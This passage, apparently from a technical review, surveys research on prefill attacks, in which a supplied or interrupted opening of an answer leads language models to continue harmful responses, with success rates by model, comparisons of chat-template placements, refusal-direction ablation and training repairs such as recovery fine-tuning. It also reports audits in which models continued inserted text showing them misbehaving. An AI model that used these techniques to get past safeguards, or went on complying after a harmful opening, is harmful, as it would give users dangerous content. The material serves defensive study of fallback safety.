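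Llama-2-7B answered 0.4% of the requests harmfully without an opening, 35% with only a phrase of agreement, and 91% with the longer opening. One of the researchers graded these answers by hand. Llama Guard, an automatic grader, put the last figure at 66% because it labelled many harmful answers safe. Vega and colleagues think the grader gave too much weight to apologetic phrases. They counted an answer as harmful even when an apology followed the harmful instructions, since a user would already have the instructions. They also noticed that some compliant answers were vague or wrong, but did not measure how many.

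Qi and colleagues looked for the place in an answer where safety training has its effect. They paired each of their 330 harmful requests with a harmful answer from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose safeguards they had broken. They then ran each answer through a chat model and the base model it came from, and at every position k compared the two models' predictions for the next token:

D(k) = Σᵥ p_chat(v | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) × log [ p_chat(v | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) / p_base(v | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ]

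The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary and is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions differ more. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, it was far larger over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted the next word much as the base model did. Other training methods can affect later parts of the answer. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), staged training suppressed harmful text about three times as strongly in total as the standard method did.

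In the reverse experiment, Qi and colleagues began the base models' answers with a refusal. The Llama-2 base model answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully when it started from scratch, but only 2.1% when its answer began with a short apology and refusal. For Gemma, the figure fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Neither model had any safety training, so the opening alone caused the drop. If a classifier stopped the first model after it had begun to decline, the partial output would probably make the second model more likely to decline too.

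### Fifty open models

The largest study of supplied openings is *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, by Lukas Struppek, Adam Gleave and Kellin Pelrine of FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute. In February 2026 they reported tests of 50 models from six developers. The 179 requests in their main set cannot be interpreted as innocent, and most concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They used 23 styles of opening and five versions of each style, so every model answered every request 115 times. For comparison, they sent each request another 115 times with no opening.

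Two other models graded the answers. One gave a yes or no, and the other scored each answer from 0 to 5 on how much it would help someone do harm. An answer counted as a success only if it got a yes and a score of at least 4.

Struppek and colleagues report two success rates. The best-strategy rate is the share of requests for which at least one of an opening style's five versions works, reported for the style that did best on that model. It describes someone who already knows which style suits the model and makes five attempts. The any-strategy rate is the share of requests for which at least one of the 115 openings works, so it describes someone who tries them all.

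Repetition alone can produce a high any-strategy rate. At the 2% chance per attempt in the earlier invented example, at least one of 115 independent attempts would succeed about 90% of the time. The comparison without openings removes this problem because it allows the same number of attempts. For the five-attempt figure, Struppek and colleagues split the 115 plain answers into 23 groups of five and took the group that did best.

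The results for some of the Qwen3 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, show how much the openings added:

| Model | Five attempts, request only | Five attempts, best style of opening | 115 attempts, request only | 115 attempts, all openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 55% | 82% | 75% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14% | 74% | 32% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 16% | 55% | 40% | 96% |
| Qwen3-30B | 11% | 53% | 23% | 90% |
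| Qwen3-32B | 28% | 82% | 66% | 98% |

Six larger and more recent models did no better overall. The best-strategy rate was 74% for GLM-4.7 and above 90% for Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B and the Instruct version of Qwen3-Next. The any-strategy rate was close to 100% for all five. The Thinking version of Qwen3-Next had the lowest rates, at about 32% for the best strategy and 75% for any strategy.

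DeepSeek-R1 also gave a harmful answer to 83% of the requests within 115 attempts when it had no opening. A service that used such a model as its fallback would gain little safety by having it restart the answer, at least against persistent users. A restart would make a large difference for Qwen3-30B, which answered 23% of the requests harmfully without openings and 90% with them.

In a smaller study, *Sockpuppetting*, Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) counted a request as a success if any of three easily written openings worked. The success rate varied widely by model: 22% for Gemma-7B, 90% for Llama-3.1-8B and 99% for Qwen3-8B. Using three openings instead of one standard phrase raised the rate by as much as 38 percentage points.

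### Size

A fallback model is often smaller than the model it replaces, so it would matter if smaller models were more vulnerable. Struppek and colleagues found that size made little difference to the any-strategy rate in most families, though in Qwen3-2507 Thinking the larger models were more vulnerable. Vega and colleagues had earlier found the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 somewhat more resistant than the 7-billion one, with attack success rates of 51% and 66% as measured with Llama Guard.

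The any-strategy rate is a poor measure of such differences because it is so close to 100% that it can barely vary. The best-strategy figures in the table vary more, falling from 82% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 55% for the 14-billion-parameter one, then returning to 82% for the 32-billion-parameter one. A developer could not predict from these figures how a second model of a given size would behave, and would have to test it.

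Size mattered somewhat when the models were given only the request. The smallest Qwen3 model gave a harmful answer to 75% of the requests within 115 attempts, compared with 40% for the 14-billion-parameter model. With openings, the figures were 92% and 96%. A safety test that sent only bare requests would rank the larger model as much safer, but that ranking would not hold for someone who could try many openings.

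### Models that reason first

With models that reason before they answer, Struppek and colleagues usually placed the opening at the start of the reasoning. When this worked on DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking, GLM-4.7 or the Qwen3 models, nearly all of the harmful text typically appeared in the reasoning, and the model often then refused in its visible answer. They counted these cases as successes because the reasoning contained organised instructions or working code. Someone who runs an open model can read the reasoning. A service that hides it would show users only the refusal, so the published rates overstate how often its users would see harmful text.

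GPT-OSS-120B was fairly resistant when the opening was placed in its reasoning, with an any-strategy rate of 25%. When the reasoning was left empty and the opening was placed in the visible answer, the rate was at least 99%. The second setup is closer to continuing another model's answer, which also skips the reasoning on many open models, though Qwen3-Next and the Qwen3-2507 models generally reasoned anyway.

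Skipping the reasoning also made GPT-OSS-120B less capable. It normally solved 96.2% of the problems in a standard mathematics test, but its score fell by 10 to 54 percentage points, depending on the style of opening. On graduate-level science questions, its score fell by about 15 points on average. A second model in this position might therefore fail at a step that requires calculation. Struppek and colleagues point out that many harmful requests need only factual knowledge, which is less affected when a model skips its reasoning. Qwen3-Next, which kept its reasoning, lost little on the mathematics test with most openings.

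### Longer openings

Classifiers can stop an answer after a few words or after several pages. Qi and colleagues measured the effect of length by giving Llama-2-7B-Chat the first 5, 10, 20 or 40 tokens of harmful answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model answered none of the requests harmfully without an opening, 42% after 5 tokens (three or four words), 52% after 10, 56% after 20 and 57% after 40. Most of the increase came from the first five tokens.

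In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) mainly present a way to restore refusals while a model is writing, but they also tested models without it. They fine-tuned a GPT model to answer harmful requests, which produced answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens. They cut these answers off at various points, gave them to other models as unfinished replies, and checked the next 50 tokens for phrases that signal a refusal.

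On one common set of harmful requests, the untreated open models almost always refused when they saw only the request, but refused less than 10% of the time after a 25-token opening. The refusal rate of Claude Sonnet 4, which Zhang and colleagues describe as strongly aligned, fell more slowly but was below 25% after 100 tokens. After 500 tokens, Gemma-2-9B refused between 0% and 1.3% of the time on four sets of requests. Average refusal rates did not recover with longer openings of up to 2,500 tokens.

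These figures look worse than Qi and colleagues' 57%, but the two teams measured different things. Qi and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether the answer was harmful, while Zhang and colleagues looked only for refusals. A model that does not refuse may still drift into generalities, change the subject or stop helping after the 50 tokens they checked. Zhang and colleagues' results therefore show that models seldom break off a long harmful answer straight away, but not how much harm the rest of the answer would do.

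In both experiments, openings with more tokens also contained more of the harmful answer, so either the length or the content could have lowered the refusal rate. Separating the two effects would require comparing long openings that contain little of the harmful answer with short ones that contain much of it. Struppek and colleagues leave the effect of length to future work.

In Zhang and colleagues' data, 2,500 tokens is about two-thirds of an average answer, so a refusal at that point would prevent only the last third. The refusal rate therefore matters most when the classifier acts early. Qi and colleagues' results suggest that even a few tokens can lower the refusal rate.

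### Closed models

Outside researchers can run these experiments on a closed model only if its developer lets them write in the assistant's turn. In *Prefill-Based Jailbreak*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested five closed models that allowed this, along with the open model DeepSeek V3, on 520 harmful requests. With one fixed form of opening, the success rate was 4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 12% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 37% for an experimental Gemini 2.0 Pro, 49% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 91% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. When another model revised the opening after each failure, the rate rose to 12% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 23% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and at least 85% for the other three closed models.

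Li and colleagues also put irrelevant text in the assistant's turn. The success rate then stayed below 8% for every model, so the effect depends on the content of the opening.

Claude's low rates may be partly due to an outside filter. Under the revised openings, its answers often ended after a few words, and Li and colleagues suspect that a filter was cutting them off. If so, Claude itself may have been less resistant than it appeared. Zhang and colleagues' result for Claude Sonnet 4 also suggests that resistance to a short phrase of agreement is a poor predictor of resistance to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, though the models and measures were different.

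Li and colleagues also combined the fixed opening with an existing technique that disguises harmful requests, and these results are more relevant to fallbacks than the headline figures. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the opening alone succeeded 12% of the time, the disguise alone 38%, and the two together 73%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 4%, 64% and 74%. The same combination can arise in a fallback when a disguised request has got past the first model, but tests that use plainly harmful requests don't cover it.

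All of these closed models are out of date, and the success rates measured on them are weak evidence about current models. Newer closed models are harder for outsiders to test. Anthropic has withdrawn partial-turn prefill, so researchers can no longer write the opening of a reply for its fallback models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, to continue.

Anthropic runs its own tests, and the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 already had a section on susceptibility to prefill. But outsiders can't learn how often a model completes a harmful answer from a comparison between two versions, such as Anthropic's of Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5. The large open models in Struppek and colleagues' study date from 2025, so even the most recent broad results are about a generation behind current models.

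### What counts as a success

A success rate depends heavily on the grader. With the best style of opening, Qwen3-14B's success rate was 91% according to one of Struppek and colleagues' graders and 98% according to the other. When an answer had to satisfy both, the rate was 55%. The opening had raised that stricter rate from 16%, so the choice of grading rule made about as much difference as the opening did. Comparisons between studies with different graders are therefore unreliable, and comparisons within a study are much safer.

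Models with similar success rates can also give answers of very different quality. Struppek and colleagues compared the prefilled models with "uncensored" versions, whose weights had been altered to remove refusals, and had GPT-5.2 judge which answer was clearer, more complete and more thorough. GPT-5.2 chose the prefilled model's answer 87% of the time for GPT-OSS-120B, but chose the uncensored version's answer 86% and 92% of the time for the two Qwen3-Next models. For those two models, prefilling with all the openings had produced roughly the same success rates as removing the refusals.

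Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct. Struppek and colleagues expect most were, because the same models are usually accurate on harmless questions, but they say checking would take sensitive expertise. A success in these tests means an automatic grader found the answer substantially helpful, but the answer may still contain an error that would make the instructions fail.

### From a composed opening to an interrupted answer

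These experiments already test whether one model will continue text that another wrote. Struppek and colleagues had an uncensored version of Gemma3-27B write the openings for 20 of their 23 styles, and made the other three by altering its text with simple programs. Vega, Qi and Zhang and their colleagues also used text written by a different model. The models being tested often continued the text, so a second model will not reliably refuse merely because another model wrote the beginning.

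However, a model without safeguards wrote these openings at the researchers' request, to get harmful answers out of other models. Many contained agreement or a pretext but little substance. In a real fallback, by contrast, the first model has safety training and is trying to answer the user. Its partial output may include warnings, keep to general information or explain how to prevent the harm, and any of these could make the second model more cautious.

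A real partial output could also have a stronger effect than a composed opening, because it is usually about the subject of the request and may run to hundreds of tokens. Struppek and colleagues found that openings that mentioned the subject generally worked better than generic ones. Across six large models, the average success rate for a single style of opening ranged from below 20% to 74%. The success rate for an interrupted answer could fall anywhere in that range, or outside it.

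The number of attempts also differs. In a fallback, the second model normally continues one partial output, once, and nobody has selected that output for its effect. Struppek and colleagues' best-strategy rate allows five attempts with the most effective style, so it would overstate the risk of a single handover even if the openings were otherwise realistic. A persistent user could resend the request to get new partial outputs, but each time would have to get past the first model and trigger its classifier at a useful point.

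The requests in these tests may also be easier than the ones that matter most in a fallback. Struppek and colleagues mainly used general questions that need little reasoning, and did not test highly specialised or technically complex ones. They expect prefilling to work on those too, but say the success rate and answer quality might differ.

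## The same text as raw completion, assistant turn or quotation

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers placed the opening in an unfinished assistant turn. Software can also hand the second model a partial output as plain text without chat markers, as a finished earlier answer, or as a quotation in the user's message. The words stay the same, but the model starts writing at a different point:

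| Placement | What the second model reads, in order | Where its own text begins |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text | Request, partial output | Mid-sentence, with no sign of who is speaking |
| Unfinished assistant turn | Request, assistant marker, partial output | Mid-sentence, in the same answer |
| Finished assistant turn | Request, assistant marker, partial output, closing marker, new user message, assistant marker | At the start of a new answer |
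| Quotation | Request and partial output in one user message, assistant marker | At the start of a new answer |

Because models usually refuse in their first few words, a finished turn or a quotation leaves more room for a refusal.

### Base models

*Base LLMs refuse too*, a September 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, reports that three base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average, despite having had no training as assistants. The chat models built from them refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests. The base models were Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, all small and now more than two years old. The test used 100 harmful requests and counted only answers that began with a common refusal phrase, so it may have missed some refusals.

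However, these models received each request as a dialogue that stopped where the assistant's reply would begin, rather than as raw text. A refusal is a plausible continuation of such a dialogue, since an assistant may well turn down a harmful request. In the comments on *Base LLMs refuse too*, one reader reports trying the same thing with Pythia 12B, another base model. It refused 13% of harmful requests in a bare dialogue format, and 100% when the prompt first introduced the assistant as helpful and polite. Some of those refusals were claims of inability rather than objections to the request.

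Other commenters doubted that the newer models were pure base models. Gemma 2's developers had filtered unsafe material out of its training text, and the training text for Qwen 2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, included instructions and text written by earlier Qwen models. These doubts don't apply to LLaMA 1 because its training text predates ChatGPT, but it still refused about half of the harmful requests.

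So a base model's refusal depends on what kind of text it appears to be continuing. A partial output that already complies with the request makes a refusal less likely. Vega and colleagues relied on this when they used the base version of Llama-2 to write the harmful openings for their experiment. A base model would be an odd choice of second model, but a developer can create a similar situation by sending text to a chat model without the usual chat markers.

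### Chat models without their usual markers

Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, compared two ways of reaching the same chat model. The team, from the Chinese company Huawei, sent harmful requests to DeepSeek V3.2 through its chat interface and through a completion interface designed to fill gaps in a text. They also tested other commercial models by adding an assistant message with a short opening that agreed to help. On one common set of requests, the attack success rates were:

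| Model | Request only | With an opening |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, completion interface | 41% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, chat interface | 2% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 2% | 76% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.2 | under 1% | under 1% |

With DeepSeek, changing the interface raised the rate from 2% to 41%, even with no partial answer to continue. On a second set of requests, it rose from 0% to 54%. The interfaces may differ in more than their markers, so the markers may not explain the whole gap. But a developer who built a fallback on a completion interface could lose much of the second model's refusal behaviour, even before any effect from the partial output.

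The low rates for Claude and GPT are harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted prefill, so it had an unfinished answer to continue. But the opening was short, and Zhang and colleagues found that the older Claude Sonnet 4 was much worse at resisting long openings than short ones. Li and colleagues used the same message structure for GPT-5.2 as for Claude. If OpenAI's software treated the added message as a finished answer, the result is weak evidence about how GPT-5.2 handles continuation.

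*Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) reports that a trivial change to the chat template was enough to defeat refusal in six of eight open models of about 7 billion parameters.

### The markers before the answer

In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) offer a reason the markers matter so much. They studied the template region, the fixed tokens between the end of the user's message and the start of the answer. They tested six chat models from 2023 and 2024, each with at most 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families.

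Leong and colleagues paired harmful instructions with harmless ones of the same length and measured how much weight the models gave to each part of the input. With harmful instructions, the weight shifted from the instruction to the template region. When the researchers altered the models' internal values in that region only, without changing the request's wording, the models became much more likely to comply. The researchers conclude that these models rely too heavily on the template region when deciding whether to refuse.

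The order of the text would then matter, because a language model processes each token using only the tokens before it. In a continuation, the template region comes before the partial output and so contains no information about it. When the partial output is quoted or placed in a finished assistant turn, the last template region comes after it and can reflect both the request and the partial output. If the finding holds for current models, the model's usual decision about whether to refuse can take the partial output into account in these two placements, but not in a continuation. Leong and colleagues did not test partial outputs, so this is an inference from their results.

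Further training can also weaken refusal in the format that a chat service uses. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, trained three small chat models on harmless instructions, using the output of larger models as a guide. Half of the runs used the chat template and half used plain text, but all the safety tests used the chat template. These are the attack success rates on the set of harmful requests where each model's rate rose most:

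| Small model | Before training | Trained with plain text | Trained with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 12% | 30% | 40% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 18% | 18% | 31% |

Budathoki and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to the small model's template, but their figures only partly support this. When they gave the large and small models different templates, the attack success rates of the LLaMA and Gemma models rose by at most about 2 percentage points. The large increases came when both models used the same template, as is usual.

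A company may use such training to produce a cheap second model as a fallback. Even if the training data is harmless, the model may refuse less often than before, including when it starts the answer over. The company would need to repeat its safety tests after the training, in the format the service uses.

### Finished assistant turns

Anthropic regularly tests what its models do after a finished turn that they did not write. In the audit for its June 2026 system card, an investigator model ran about 2,900 sessions with each model under test. The investigator could insert harmful assistant messages into the conversation as though the tested model had written them. Another model scored the tested model's behaviour from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

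Claude Mythos 5 scored about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6 on this measure, and worse than Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as somewhat more vulnerable to prefill than its other recent models. It was also more likely to continue inserted text in which it appeared to be misbehaving on its own initiative, and the UK AI Security Institute saw the same tendency. Anthropic does not consider this fully new or actively dangerous.

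The September card reports a larger audit of about 4,100 sessions per model. Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic notes that some sessions also inserted text into the model's private reasoning, which its customers cannot do. Scores from the two cards are not directly comparable because Anthropic changed the scenarios and the scoring model between them. Even within one card, the absolute scores depend on which scenarios Anthropic chose, so it recommends using them mainly to compare models.

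When one model takes over from another, the second model's score matters more than the first's. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, which take over from Fable 5, both did better than Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5. The result is less encouraging for Sonnet 5, which takes over from Sonnet 5.5 and did worse than Mythos 5.1.

However, these scores don't measure the handover, in which the second model receives an unfinished turn. This is the more powerful kind of prefill. A model that reliably refuses at the start of a new turn could still continue an answer from the middle of a sentence.

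The scores are more relevant to the turn after a successful fallback. If the user asks for more detail, the second model begins a new turn with the partial output in an earlier assistant message. This is close to the situation in the audit, although the investigator wrote its messages to provoke bad behaviour, and in a real fallback the second model wrote part of the earlier message itself.

### Quotation

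The same text can be far less effective in the user's message than at the start of the response. Li and colleagues' main experiment tested 32 open models from 13 families, released between September 2023 and December 2025. Another model rewrote each harmful request as the first line of someone's plan to carry it out. The researchers placed this line either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the response.

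Placing the stronger version of the text at the end of the user's message raised the average attack success rate by 5.0 percentage points when models answered directly and by 2.8 points when they reasoned first. Placing it at the start of the response raised the rate by 41.4 and 34.6 points, respectively. The wording was identical, so the difference came from the text's position relative to the markers. Li and colleagues suggest that safety training teaches models to judge what a user writes, but not to examine text already in their own answer.

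The gap is smaller in the answers that users would see. For models that reasoned first, a response counted as harmful if either the reasoning or the visible answer was harmful. Li and colleagues give separate figures for nine of these models on one set of requests. On average, 8.5% of visible answers were harmful when the text was in the user's message, and 16.6% when it began the response. For whole responses, the figures were 11.8% and 32.5%.

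Putting such text in the user's message is not safe with every model either. Llama-3.1-70B gave harmful answers to 7.9% of one set of requests when the text was at the end of the user's message. After further training on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, it gave harmful answers to 58.6%. A fallback that relied on quotation would need to be tested with the specific second model it uses.

Li and colleagues did not present the text as somebody else's work or ask the model to assess it, as a prompt quoting the text could. Doing so might make the second model more critical. However, their text expressed willingness to help but contained hardly any of the answer. A real partial output could include facts and completed steps, which the second model can use even if they are quoted.

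The risk of quoting the answer depends largely on what the message asks the second model to do with it. If the second model agrees to finish the quoted answer, the user gets the same harmful text that a continuation would have produced. Asking for a critique can also be risky, because corrections are a form of help. If the first model had written 48 instead of 84 in the baking-soda problem, a second model that only corrected the mistake would have given the student the number they needed. For a dangerous procedure, a list of errors could be more useful to the user than the original fragment.

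A safer design would ask the second model only for a verdict on whether it should help, and hide any explanation from the user. The software could then continue the answer, restart it or stop. The second model could also reason before giving its verdict, which many models cannot do when they continue a visible answer. Reasoning may make harmful responses less likely. Given an opening for its response, GPT-OSS-120B responded harmfully to none of one set of requests when it reasoned and to 35% when it answered directly. But the opening was in a different place in the two cases, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

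The verdict would have to be quite accurate to make continuation as safe as a restart. In the earlier invented example, the second model completed 60 of 100 harmful answers when it continued and 10 when it started over. A verdict that stopped 70% of those 60 would leave 18. It would have to stop more than 83% to match the restart, and it would also stop some harmless answers.

When the second model judges the text, it could miss the same disguised requests that it would go on to complete. A weaker model may also lack the knowledge to recognise danger in a stronger model's text, as Roytburg and colleagues' results on science reasoning suggest.

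Li and colleagues come closest to testing quotation, but they compared two placements of an opening composed for the study and did not ask the model to judge it. A direct test would give the same second model real partial outputs as an unfinished turn, as a finished turn and as a quotation to judge. For comparison, the model would also restart the answer without the partial output.

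## Why a begun answer weakens refusal, and attempts to repair it

A model that continues a harmful answer may have failed to detect the harm, or may have detected it and continued anyway. A repair has to teach the model to detect harm better in the first case, but only to act on what it already detects in the second. To explain why models continue, some researchers have studied the numbers that open models compute as they process text. Others have changed models so that they refuse even after a harmful beginning.

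### A direction for refusal

Each layer of a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers called a hidden state. To find refusal in these numbers, researchers record the hidden states for many harmful requests, which the model refuses, and for many harmless ones. They average each group and subtract:

r = mean h(harmful) − mean h(harmless)

The result, r, is a direction. A hidden state can lie more or less far along it, much as a place on a map can lie further north or south.

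The direction might accompany refusal without causing it, so researchers test it by changing hidden states while the model runs. If it does cause refusal, adding r to the hidden states for a harmless request should make the model refuse. Replacing each hidden state h with h − (h·r / |r|²) r removes the direction, and the model should then stop refusing harmful requests. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, ran the second test on 200 harmful requests. Removing the direction raised the share of requests answered harmfully from 2.5% to 92% for Llama-3-8B and from 1.5% to 60% for Gemma-2-9B.

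A single direction doesn't capture everything about refusal, however. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, used a weak opening that didn't always prevent Qwen2.5-1.5B from refusing, and tried to predict from the model's hidden states which of 70 harmful requests it would refuse. The best single direction scored 0.73 and a classifier that used the whole hidden state scored about 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

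### What a begun answer changes

Kwon, an independent researcher, published this study of prefill in July 2026. It covers four open models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and some tests include models with 7 and 14 billion. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused all 100 harmful requests without a prefilled opening, but only three when its answers were prefilled with a short phrase of agreement.

Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier, to score how harmful a request is from the model's hidden states at the request's last token. The harmful requests that Qwen went on to answer scored 0.975 on average, and harmless requests scored 0.055. Qwen therefore complied even though its hidden states encoded the harm. The opening of the answer could not have lowered the score, because it comes after the request.

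To find where refusal fails, Kwon added the harm direction back into the response. This restored refusal for 48% of requests at layer 12 and 33% at layer 8, compared with 14% and 16% for random directions of the same size. Within a window covering the opening and the next 18 tokens, adding the direction to the first half restored refusal for 42% of requests, about as many as adding it throughout. Adding it to the second half restored it for only 6%, even at double strength.

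A fuller correction worked better. Kwon measured the average difference between Qwen's hidden states when it refused and when it complied, then added that difference to the first half of its responses to 100 new requests. Qwen refused 74% of them. The same procedure at layer 16 of Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model, brought refusals to 69%.

Kwon also stopped the early part of the response from attending to the opening. Refusals rose from 3% to 24%, and the share of responses with harmful content fell from 51% to 18%. Blocking an equal amount of attention to other text had almost no effect. Under the same test, harmful content also fell from 64% to 25% in the base version of the model, which has no safety training.

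The base model has no trained refusal that an opening could disable. Kwon concludes that the opening works mainly because models tend to continue a text, with a small additional effect specific to safety training. This agrees with Qi and colleagues' finding that a chat model behaves much like its base model once an answer is under way. It also means that a partial output can weaken refusal without any special wording.

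Kwon's openings were only a few words long, so these results don't show which positions would matter after several hundred tokens. Even among these short openings, adding the harm direction restored refusal for 86% of requests after a single word, but for no more than 12% after a longer opening that promised a detailed answer.

In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) tracked two internal signals in Llama-3.1-8B, one for refusal and one for harmfulness, through the opening of an answer. They measured both in standard deviations above the average for harmless requests. In 383 cases where the model went on to answer harmfully, the refusal signal fell from 1.57 at the start of the opening to 0.72 at its end, then averaged 0.23 as the model wrote. The harmfulness signal fell much less, from 1.55 to 1.30, then averaged 1.15.

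Yang and colleagues call this pattern "refusal-state erosion". In the 189 cases where the attack failed, the refusal signal was still 1.66 at the end of the opening. But it had also started higher, at 2.16, so part of the difference was there from the first token. Both studies suggest that these models detect harm without acting on it, at least for plainly harmful requests.

### Classifiers that read only the request

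Kwon's practical conclusion is that a begun answer cannot affect a safety classifier placed on the request alone, because the classifier's input stays the same. Kwon notes that many services already have such filters, and presents the study as an explanation of why they resist prefill.

The probe itself would make a poor filter. It flagged every harmful request in the main test and none of the ordinary harmless ones, but it wrongly flagged 12% of the harmless requests in the XSTest test set, which are written to sound dangerous. On harmful requests worded differently from its training examples, its average score dropped from 0.97 to 0.49, just below the threshold for flagging.

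A filter on the request has another weakness in a fallback. If a classifier stopped the first model partway through its answer, the request alone had usually not been enough to trigger a block, so the requests that lead to a continuation are the ones the filter is most likely to miss. Some may be disguised, and Kwon's argument does not cover disguises, which change the request itself. The evidence of harm may be in the partial output, so a filter for continuations would have to check that output too.

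### Training on answers that turn back

Qi and colleagues found that safety training contains almost no answers that begin harmfully and then stop, and they tried to fill this gap. They wrote 256 examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training steps, the model learned to refuse straight after the request. In the other half, it received the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and learned to refuse from there, even mid-sentence.

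They mixed in ordinary requests x′ with the model's own original answers y′, so that it would stay helpful. The training minimised

0.2 × E[−log p(r | x, h₁…hₖ)] + 0.8 × E[−log p(y′ | x′)]

where k is the number of harmful tokens supplied and E is the average over examples. The first term is small when the model refuses after a harmful start, and the second when it answers ordinary requests as before.

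Retraining Llama-2-7B-Chat cut the attack success rate from 42% to 3% after a 5-token opening, and from 57% to 4.5% after a 40-token opening. In a general test of helpfulness, graders preferred the original model's answers to a reference model's 51.8% of the time, and the retrained model's answers to the reference model's 49.5% of the time.

The protection weakens when the harmful opening is longer than those used in training. Zhang and colleagues gave 500 tokens of a harmful answer to a version of Gemma-2-9B with this training. It refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests, while the untreated model almost never refused. When Yang and colleagues applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B, at most 1% of attacks with a short opening succeeded, but 56% to 66% succeeded with 500 tokens. On Qwen3.5-4B, 4% to 18% of the 500-token attacks succeeded.

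Later training can also undo the repair. When Zhang and colleagues trained the repaired Gemma model on harmless instructions for just 50 steps, its refusal rate after a 100-token opening fell from 90% to 10%. A company that trains its fallback model after the repair would have to test it again.

The obvious change for a handover would be to train on longer partial answers. Choosing the harmless examples is harder. Qi and colleagues used everyday instructions, but the harmless answers in a handover are ones that a classifier has just mistaken for dangerous. A model that has learned to break off dangerous-looking answers might break off these too, unless its training included many of them.

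### Recovering from another model's reasoning

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, began with an experiment that resembles a handover. They took the first 200 words of one model's private reasoning, had another model continue from there, and measured how often its final answer to 313 harmful requests was safe. The text came from the least safe and the safest of five models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Qwen3-4B, in the last row, is from outside that group:

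| Model that continues | Own reasoning | Start from the least safe model | Start from the safest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen-7B | 36% | 21% | 64% |
| Distilled Llama-8B | 58% | 45% | 71% |
| Distilled Qwen-14B | 68% | 48% | 69% |
| Distilled Qwen-32B | 72% | 35% | 74% |
| Qwen3-4B | 95% | 77% | 84% |

A careful beginning made most of the models safer. But Qwen3-4B, which was already safer than either source model, became less safe when it continued text from either one. So a second model could generally become safer by continuing the text of a safer first model. A blocked answer is less likely to help, because the first model was usually complying when the classifier stopped it.

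Peng and colleagues then used such beginnings in a training method called RECAP. They inserted up to 500 words of misleading reasoning into half of the safety prompts. This reasoning supported helping with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The model continued from there, and its reward depended only on the final answer, so it had to abandon the inserted reasoning to earn the reward.

RECAP raised the share of safe answers after an unsafe beginning from 45% to 99% for the distilled Llama-8B and from 49% to 98% for the distilled Qwen-14B. The same reinforcement learning without inserted reasoning reached only 79% and 81%, so the rest of the gain came from the insertions. RECAP did not worsen performance on harmless tasks. The Llama model's helpfulness score on XSTest was 90% before training, 78% after reinforcement learning without the insertions and 92% after RECAP, and its score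 on a standard mathematics test rose slightly.

Too much unsafe reasoning in the training data made the model less safe. When every harmful training request came with unsafe reasoning, the model did not learn to begin safely by itself and was less safe than when only some did. Insertions of 700 words made it less safe and less helpful than insertions of 500.

RECAP trains a model to correct itself while it reasons, but a model that continues a visible answer often cannot reason first. Peng and colleagues came closer to that situation in one of their harder tests, where they replaced all of the reasoning with unsafe text, so the model had to go straight to its answer. The RECAP-trained Llama model still answered safely 98% of the time, compared with 70% after ordinary reinforcement learning. However, it was still writing its visible answer from the first word, where refusing is easiest.

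Two related methods also act on the reasoning, so they too would be of little use to a model that cannot reason first. *AdvChain* (2025) trains models on reasoning that drifts toward either compliance or excessive caution and is then corrected. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and inserts a short safety reminder when a monitor finds the reasoning unsafe. In LlamaV-o1, a model that reasons about images and text, this cut the success rate of one set of attacks from 63% to 6%. Intervening in the first one to three reasoning steps was usually enough.

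### Reusing the assistant marker

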